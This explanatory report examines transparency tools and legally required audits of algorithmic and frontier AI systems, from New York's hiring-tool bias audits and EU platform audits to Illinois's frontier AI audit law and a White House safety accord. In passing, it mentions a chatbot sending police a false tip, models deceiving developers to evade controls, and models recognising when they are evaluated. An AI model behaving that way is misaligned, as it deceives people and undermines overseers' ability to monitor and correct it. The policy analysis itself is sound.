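Donated conversations let researchers read what the chatbot wrote. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them, and Chatterji and colleagues used it to check their classifiers against human judgement. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers could follow how a delusion developed over many conversations, which aggregate statistics would not show.

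Nineteen people who came forward because they were harmed cannot show how common the harm is. Larger sets of donated conversations can mislead for the same reason. Suppose 1% of users get harmful advice, and they are ten times as likely as others to donate their conversations. About 9% of donors (10 out of every 109) would then have received harmful advice. A random sample avoids this bias but needs to be large. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 22% chance of including none of them.

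Incident databases record harm that somebody has already noticed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by volunteers and editors, relies heavily on news reports. It can show that a kind of failure has happened and often who was involved, but the number of entries depends on what journalists cover. An incident that only the company knows about will be missing. For example, no such database could have listed Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 until the tip became public in October.

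For chatbots, the closest equivalent to vetted access would probably let researchers set the question while the company keeps the conversations. The union's academic partner could define "discouraging advice" and test a classifier on donated conversations to measure its errors. The company would then run the classifier on a random sample of real conversations and return only the counts for each age group. The results would still depend on the company running the right program on the right data, and on users having mentioned their age. But outsiders would choose what to measure, which they cannot do with the reports companies publish now.

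### Canada's register of government AI

Governments can also publish a list of the AI systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so, and in November 2025 Canada released a register for its federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian register, which came from 42 departments and agencies.

Each entry in the register has fields for the system's name, purpose, main users, stage of development, capabilities, data sources and results. Other fields record who developed it, which vendor was involved and whether it uses personal information. People cannot ask questions about a system they do not know exists. The register solves this problem for public bodies, but the DSA does not address it for private employers. A journalist could use the register to find every department that buys from a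 particular vendor.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, mostly to make government work more efficient. Internal tools can still affect the public. For example, one might summarise a benefit claim for the official who decides it. Das and colleagues mainly criticise the register for including little about the people around the software: how much discretion officials have, what training they receive and how they deal with uncertain results. They argue that it presents AI as "reliable tooling" when it should present decisions that people can contest.

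Suppose a Canadian department used the screening system. Its entry could name the provider and state that the system scores job applications, but omit that no recruiter reads applications scoring below 70. A rejected applicant would learn that the department uses AI but not whether anyone could have overruled it.

Das and colleagues studied the register's entries, not the systems, so they can show that the register does not describe officials' training or discretion, but not that officials lack either. They also did not calculate how often their coders agreed when interpreting the text. Some information, such as descriptions of training, may be missing simply because the form has no field for it. Canada requires a separate impact assessment for automated decision systems, which covers some of what the register leaves out.

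More fields would improve the descriptions, but an entry would still record what a department intended the system to do. To observe the system's effects, the public would need regular figures on outcomes, such as the pass rate of each group and the number of decisions officials overturned.

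## What have legally required algorithm audits achieved?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some private employers to publish outcome figures of this kind for their hiring software. It was the first law to make companies commission independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The DSA's yearly audits of very large platforms produced their first public reports in 2024. The AI Act will require checks on high-risk systems before they go on sale.

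### What New York's bias audit measures

Under Local Law 144, an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how a hiring tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who advance. Dividing that rate by the highest rate of any group gives the group's impact ratio. For the screening system, the result might be:

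- Men: 300 of 1,000 pass (30%), so the impact ratio is 30 / 30 = 1.00.
- Women: 210 of 1,000 pass (21%), so the impact ratio is 21 / 30 = 0.70.

A ratio below 0.80 breaches the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 complies with this law and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide the effect of a cut-off. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women score above the median, but 300 men and only 210 women reach the retailer's cut-off of 70. The impact ratio would still be 1.00. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the law's measures for failing to represent how employers use these tools. The audit also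 leaves out age and disability, so it would not reveal the screening system's gap between older and younger applicants.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city keeps no public collection of audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The retailer relies on the score alone when it rejects everyone below 70, so the law would cover its software. If recruiters read every application and treated the score as one of several equal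 factors, the retailer could use the same software without an audit.

Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the words, as industry wanted.

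### Why are there so few published audits?

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports what 155 Cornell University students found when they searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

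Some of the other employers may be breaking the law. Others may have decided that it does not apply to them, have no such tool, or still be looking for an auditor. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

There is some evidence for both explanations. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it used such tools only for jobs outside New York. But several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the audits. Nobody can say which explanation accounts for more of the missing audits, because there is no list of employers that use covered tools.

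Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of employers' discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover them. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, proposed state laws would close the gap and let applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers.

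### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Selective publication could produce such a result. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools breach the rule. If every employer whose tool passes publishes its audit, and one in ten of the others does, the public sees 55 audits, of which five (9%) show a breach.

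Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain many ratios, but it shows that employers do publish some unfavourable results. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex.

Missing data make even the favourable ratios uncertain. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, and the employer does not know the sex of another 50 applicants. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.80 for women. The true ratio would be 0.53 if all 50 were women who failed (40 of 150 women pass, or about 27%) and 1.2 if all 50 were women who passed (90 of 150, or 60%).

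Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The worst case is unlikely, because it assigns every applicant with missing data to one group. The figure falls to 28% if those applicants are assumed to have the same mix of groups as the others.

Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case, a random number generator produced the scores, so the audit provided no information about how the tool scores people. The law also lets an employer use an audit based on pooled data from other companies, which may include few or none of its own applicants. An audit of the screening system could therefore combine data from ten customers with different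 cut-offs, and nobody could use it to work out how the retailer treats women.

Auditors described some of the causes to Groves and colleagues. The law places duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to release them. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split. The interviewees also disagreed about whether an auditor who advises the client on fixing the tool still counts as independent. A few early audits came from another department of the employer.

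The rules leave much of this unspecified. Cen and Alur point out that an employer can even exclude data from particular periods if it discloses the choice.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, according to DLA Piper.

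The department relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% were misrouted. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department might have caught the problem by having its own staff call the number.

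According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

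The department's lack of evidence is a weak defence, since it had done little to look for any. But the Comptroller's review does not establish widespread non-compliance either, because the 17 problems were only potential violations. All 32 companies had published audits, so the review cannot show how many employers wrongly published nothing. That number will probably remain unknown, because the department refuses to look for violations.

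### Yearly audits of very large platforms

Under Article 37 of the DSA, a very large platform or search engine must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets its duties under the Act. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to relevant data and premises. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

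For each duty, the auditor can reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or decline to reach one. The report also includes an overall opinion, which can be negative even if the platform meets most of its duties.

In the first round, published in 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services, though Temu and XNXX had not published their reports with the others. Nineteen of the other 21 services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only Stripchat's was fully positive.

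The conclusions on individual duties look better. KPMG (2026) counted 72% positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative in the first round. In the second, the figures were 79%, 15% and 6%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors, so it is partly assessing the effect of its own work. Both sets of figures add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, an auditor could reduce the negative share by declining to judge a platform that had failed.

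*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on X's compliance with its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. For example, X said it had separately assessed the risks of its data practices but did not produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the European Commission was still investigating. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

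BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group reasons that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. But an auditor can limit a conclusion to the evidence it has examined, and FTI reached conclusions while the Commission was investigating. Under the group's guidance, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties the Commission suspects a platform of breaching.

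### Missing benchmarks and company evidence

Some DSA duties are easy to check, such as the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment. It is much harder to judge whether a platform adequately reduced risks to public debate or health, because nobody has settled what "adequately" means.

Albert read all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly dealt with this by checking procedures, asking whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure against it. Platforms must also assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to make these assessments, but did not say that a particular launch should have triggered one.

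Some auditors used benchmarks that the platforms had defined. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) welcomes the fact that these benchmarks were published, because outsiders can at least see and dispute them, but criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law. The screening provider could easily pass an audit if it defined a fair score itself and then hired someone to confirm that it had followed its definition.

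Auditors also depend on data from the platforms they audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the audits of the first 19 services as a possible remedy for unreliable company data. An audit can remedy this only if the auditor checks the data against another source. Albert reports that researchers have struggled to find out what evidence the auditors used or how they examined it, so it is hard to tell whether they made this check.

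The third round of reports was available by 1 December 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. They built a public library where people can search the risk assessments and audits with an AI assistant and find the source page for each answer. KPMG published its count of the second round in January 2026, so a comparable count of the third may not appear until early 2027.

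Compact expected the third round of audits to also cover the new rules on researchers' access to data and, for services that had signed it, a code of conduct on disinformation. Auditors could also use the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark, although the guidelines are not binding. ChatGPT will be audited in a later round.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes two procedures for this conformity assessment. The system is checked either by its provider, which is called internal control, or by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task.

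Providers use internal control for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, which needs a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside body.

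The screening provider would therefore assess its own system. Even a thorough assessment would not be an audit, because nobody independent would examine the evidence. The provider would sign a declaration that the system complies, add the CE mark and register the system in an EU database, but it would not have to publish its test results.

There are no results to evaluate yet under the EU AI Act because its duties for hiring systems do not start until December 2027, the standards are unfinished, and member states are still designating notified bodies. In the meantime, Buscemi and colleagues have turned the Act's requirements into specific checks, divided into controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, and tests of how a system behaves.

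All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls. One is to assess whether people can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. In Kowalska's case, the rejection email went out two seconds after the score. An assessor who read only the written procedure might conclude that a recruiter could cancel a rejection, but running the system and timing the email would show that nobody had a realistic chance to do so.

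### What makes an audit duty work?

These laws suggest that an audit duty needs defined criteria, access that the auditor can compel, published results and a consequence for failure. Each law lacks at least one of these.

| | Local Law 144 | DSA Article 37 | AI Act, for hiring systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A formula without a pass mark | Legal duties, with few benchmarks for systemic risks | Legal requirements, with unfinished standards |
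| Access | Vendors have no duty to give auditors data | Platforms must open relevant data and premises | The provider examines its own system |
| Published results | A summary on the employer's website | Audit reports, without confidential parts | A declaration and a database entry, but no test results |
| Consequence of a bad result | None under this law | The platform must follow the recommendations or explain why not, and the Commission may investigate | The provider may not sell the system |

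The AI Act sets the strictest formal consequence for failure, but the provider of a hiring system decides whether the system has failed. The DSA gives auditors good access, but because they lack benchmarks, they have used that access mainly to check procedures. New York's law has a clear formula, but an employer risks more by publishing a bad result than by hiding it.

Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year without an audit at $547,500. Suppose an employer has a 5% chance of paying that fine, and publishing a ratio of 0.70 creates a 2% chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case. The expected cost is about $27,000 for the fine and $100,000 for the lawsuit. An employer that considered only these costs would not publish the audit.

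Lawmakers could change this calculation by raising the fine or making detection more likely. A public register would help expose missing audits, especially if employers also had to declare which hiring tools they use. Alternatively, lawmakers could stop claimants from using a published audit in court. More employers would then publish, but rejected applicants would lose some of their best evidence. A register seems the better place to start, since it would not weaken anyone's legal rights.

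### Audit-washing

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak audit to make a system look safer or fairer than the evidence justifies. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

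Such claims can do harm because New York's enforcement depends on complaints, and a rejected applicant who reads that a tool is free of bias may not complain.

Defenders reply that early audits are bound to be poor and that later ones will build on them. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a first pancake: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". Several auditors said the law had pushed clients to document their systems and discuss how they used them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out these audits, proposes more detailed criteria.

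Even weak audits have given outsiders something to check. The Comptroller could test the city's enforcement because 32 companies had published audits and researchers had found them. In Europe, DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses the audit reports to compare how platforms let influencers label paid content.

But early audits help later auditors only if the records survive and somebody tightens the criteria. Some New York employers replaced their first audit with the next one at the same web address, and researchers had to save their own copies. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could match only 13 with a report for 2024. This defence of early audits is more convincing for the DSA, where the reports remain available for comparison and new codes and guidelines are giving auditors more definite criteria. New York's law still has no pass mark, and nobody has shown whether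 it has reduced discrimination in hiring.

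## Who will audit the most advanced AI developers, and under what rules?

The largest online platforms and employers in New York City already have to hire outside auditors. Companies that build the most capable AI models do not yet have to let an auditor check how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Illinois will introduce this requirement in 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

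### Five sets of rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The laws cover developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and place most duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires an audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a move from transparency to verification.

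The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page set of promises by six companies.

| Rules | Dates | What outsiders check | Who chooses and pays them | Who sees the report | What follows a failure |
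|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Whether the developer follows the rules on its framework and reports, and how good its internal controls are | The developer | The public and the state, with redactions | Up to $1 million for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, then up to $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nothing compulsory | No rule | No audit report | Up to $1 million for a first breach of other duties |
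| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Nothing compulsory, but the developer must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators | No rule | No audit report | Up to $1 million per breach of other duties |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; the AI Office can impose fines since 2 August 2026 | The model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | The developer | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
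| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors hired by 31 December; minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the company's internal controls work | The company | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

The provider of the screening system does not train frontier models, so none of these rules would apply to it. They could apply to the developer of a language model that the provider rents.

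Under the EU code, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators can reduce scrutiny even when developers follow the code.

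The code's evaluators test a model, while the Illinois auditor examines a company. An evaluator might find that a model gives dangerous advice about a virus but never learn whether the developer followed its own release procedure. The Illinois auditor might confirm that the developer followed the procedure without testing the model.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, model reports and public statements. The auditor must also explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

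Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act's text requires a narrower audit. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so an auditor could fully comply with the Act without checking whether the developer reported an incident on time.

As in some DSA audits, the audited company writes most of the criteria. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through eight of the ten steps of making a dangerous virus, and the new model manages seven. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and applied its own threshold, but nothing in the Act lets the auditor fail the developer for setting the threshold too high. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international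 standards, so the auditor might point to a stricter standard if one existed.

Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or queries to the model. A developer may protect its secrets by requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and forbidding them to copy anything or take notes. These precautions limit leaks, but auditors who can't take notes will struggle to justify their conclusions a year later.

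Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either office requests access to the report, the developer can still make its own redactions, but must describe and justify them. The Act therefore gives officials no clear right to read the redacted text, even if they doubt the justification.

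An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can use it as a lead, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company required to hire an auditor. Developers covered by this requirement must hire an auditor every year from January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for the first report, so the public may not see any results until late 2028 or even 2029.

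### The White House Accord

Donald Trump signed the Accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

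The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and have no deadline for finishing an audit. As of 6 December, no company appears to have publicly named its auditor.

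Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. That could be useful if the auditor points out that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standard would later judge the company against the auditor's own work.

The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the Accord. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, while under the statement the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls might take a few weeks a year, but monitoring safety would require continuing access to the model, so a company could fulfil one version of the promise without fulfilling the other.

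Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

State law might give the promises some legal force. California already prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois will too. A company might break those laws if it announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, but those prohibitions would not require the company to hire an auditor.

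### When the audited company pays

The developer chooses its own auditor under every arrangement that involves one. Illinois prohibits the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a past consulting contract would disqualify an auditor.

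These rules also leave the auditor with a financial interest in having its contract renewed. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the client for another five years, so $1.5 million is at stake. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, writing it costs the firm $600,000 on average. This pressure remains even if the developer pays the same fee for a good report and a bad one, as Illinois requires.

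An auditor also has a reputation to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. Enron's bankruptcy exposed the false accounts, but a developer with weak safeguards against biological weapons may go years without an incident, and in that time nobody would learn that the auditor had been too lenient.

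Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes another conflict, in which a firm assesses controls it helped design. The Accord doesn't define independence or specify who qualifies as an auditor, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

Placing evaluators inside a company creates a social conflict of interest, even if someone else pays them. Dario Amodei has proposed giving evaluators desks alongside Anthropic's staff and the right to publish their findings. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that such auditors would go for drinks with employees on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become friends.

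Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' findings, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Someone outside the company could settle disputes by reading the full text, but Krywko's account of the proposal does not mention anyone in that role.

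### Proposals for more independent auditors

Accreditation means a recognised body checks auditors' competence and impartiality before clients rely on them. According to the Transparency Coalition, California lawmakers have created a public register of AI auditors and banned anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. A related measure would bring together working groups to write standards for auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

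A register makes it easier to exclude a bad auditor, but a registered firm would still have $600,000 to lose in the example above. Inspectors can check the audit work itself. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which examines accounting firms' files to see whether the evidence supports their conclusions. A similar body for AI would need such files, but if Illinois developers forbid auditors to take notes or copies, an inspector may find little more than the report.

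The same reform restricted movement between accounting firms and their clients. A firm generally cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. Lead partners must rotate off an audit after five years. A cooling-off period could prevent AI auditors from negotiating for a job at the developer while they write the report. A single fixed term would remove the hope of renewal, and with it the $600,000 loss, but each new auditor would spend months learning how the company works.

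Changing who chooses and pays auditors addresses the conflict of interest more directly, and experimental evidence from pollution control supports this approach. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did.

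For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The repeat measurements worked because two competent inspectors with the same instrument should get similar readings, whereas two AI evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

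Illinois already has part of the system such a fund would need. From 2027, the state will charge each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. Lawmakers could add the cost of audits to that charge and have the state choose the auditors. Developers might object that the state would then decide who sees their secrets, though the Act's security rules could also apply to state-appointed auditors.

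Some of the most prominent calls for auditor rules come from auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both firms could benefit from rules that made audits compulsory or kept out cheaper rivals. That is a reason to be cautious about a licence requirement that only established firms could meet, but not to reject disclosure of conflicts of interest, since this would place little burden on a small newcomer.

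### Too few auditors and unsettled methods

Strict independence rules can leave a developer with very few auditors to choose from. Suppose ten firms can audit a frontier developer, and each has advised three of the six companies in the Accord. If no firm may audit a company it has advised, each company has only five eligible firms on average. Some of those may lack the right specialists, whom developers are also trying to hire, or may already be busy with another developer.

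Desai wants teams to combine specialists in model behaviour with professionals who know how to examine evidence and controls, because neither kind of expertise is enough alone. A new service from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC does this for AI agents by pairing an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Desai calls the service a promising step but warns that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers.

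The shortage is one argument for letting evaluators work without a licence, as a bill drafted by Anthropic would allow. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage on overriding state laws.

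Not requiring evaluators to hold a licence would let a university laboratory or a small non-profit start work quickly. But given such a demanding test in court, it could also weaken evaluators' influence. A developer fighting an order blocking its model could attack the evaluator's qualifications, and the judge would have no official standard for assessing them. A temporary register with basic rules on competence and conflicts of interest might be a reasonable compromise while the field is small.

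A licence also can't give auditors methods that don't exist. Transluce's researchers found that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who they were talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that these signs are no longer visible in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

If lawmakers based an exam for auditors on today's tests, they might certify people in methods that stop working with the next generation of models. This is a good reason to revise technical requirements regularly, but not to delay rules on independence, because auditors can disclose consulting contracts now regardless of how the tests change.

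### Systems used only inside a company

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it, and may never release it. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A rule that begins to apply at release would not have covered those models when they found the weaknesses.

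Kwon and Casper examined how US and EU rules from 2025 treat internally deployed AI systems in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026). They identified three gaps. A rule's scope may be too ambiguous to cover internal systems. Assessments at a single point in time may miss how those systems keep changing. Regulators may also lack the information to know that an internal system exists or what it does.

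The EU's AI Act is ambiguous about whether it covers models used purely for internal processes. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, suggest that such models may fall outside the rules, but the same passage adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether a model is covered, and the AI Office would have to know about the model before it could apply the rules.

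An Illinois law passed after that analysis closes part of the first gap. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report on the model. But a large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The yearly audit checks whether the developer follows that framework, so an auditor could examine a model that the public doesn't know about.

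Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are usually due every three months, more often than a yearly audit, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. The developer writes the summary itself, and the state doesn't receive the underlying tests. The public can't obtain the summary through a freedom of information request.

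The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A well-funded company that used its model only for its own research might sell nothing. Unless its affiliates brought in more than $500 million a year, it would not count as a large frontier developer, however capable its model was, and would not need a framework or an auditor. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the Act's main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

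The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an event like the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and caused no catastrophic losses, Illinois would require a report only if the models had deceived their developer to get around its controls and so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

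The Accord is broader in this respect because it calls for controls that monitor models during training as well as deployment, which would include models the company never releases. An outside auditor who took that wording seriously would ask for a list of every large training run.

### What can an internal audit function do?

An internal audit function is a company's own team of auditors, which checks other departments and reports to the board. The Accord's second layer comes close to this. Under the EU code, signatories should also make someone responsible for assuring the board that their safety measures are adequate, and a head of internal audit is one suggested option.

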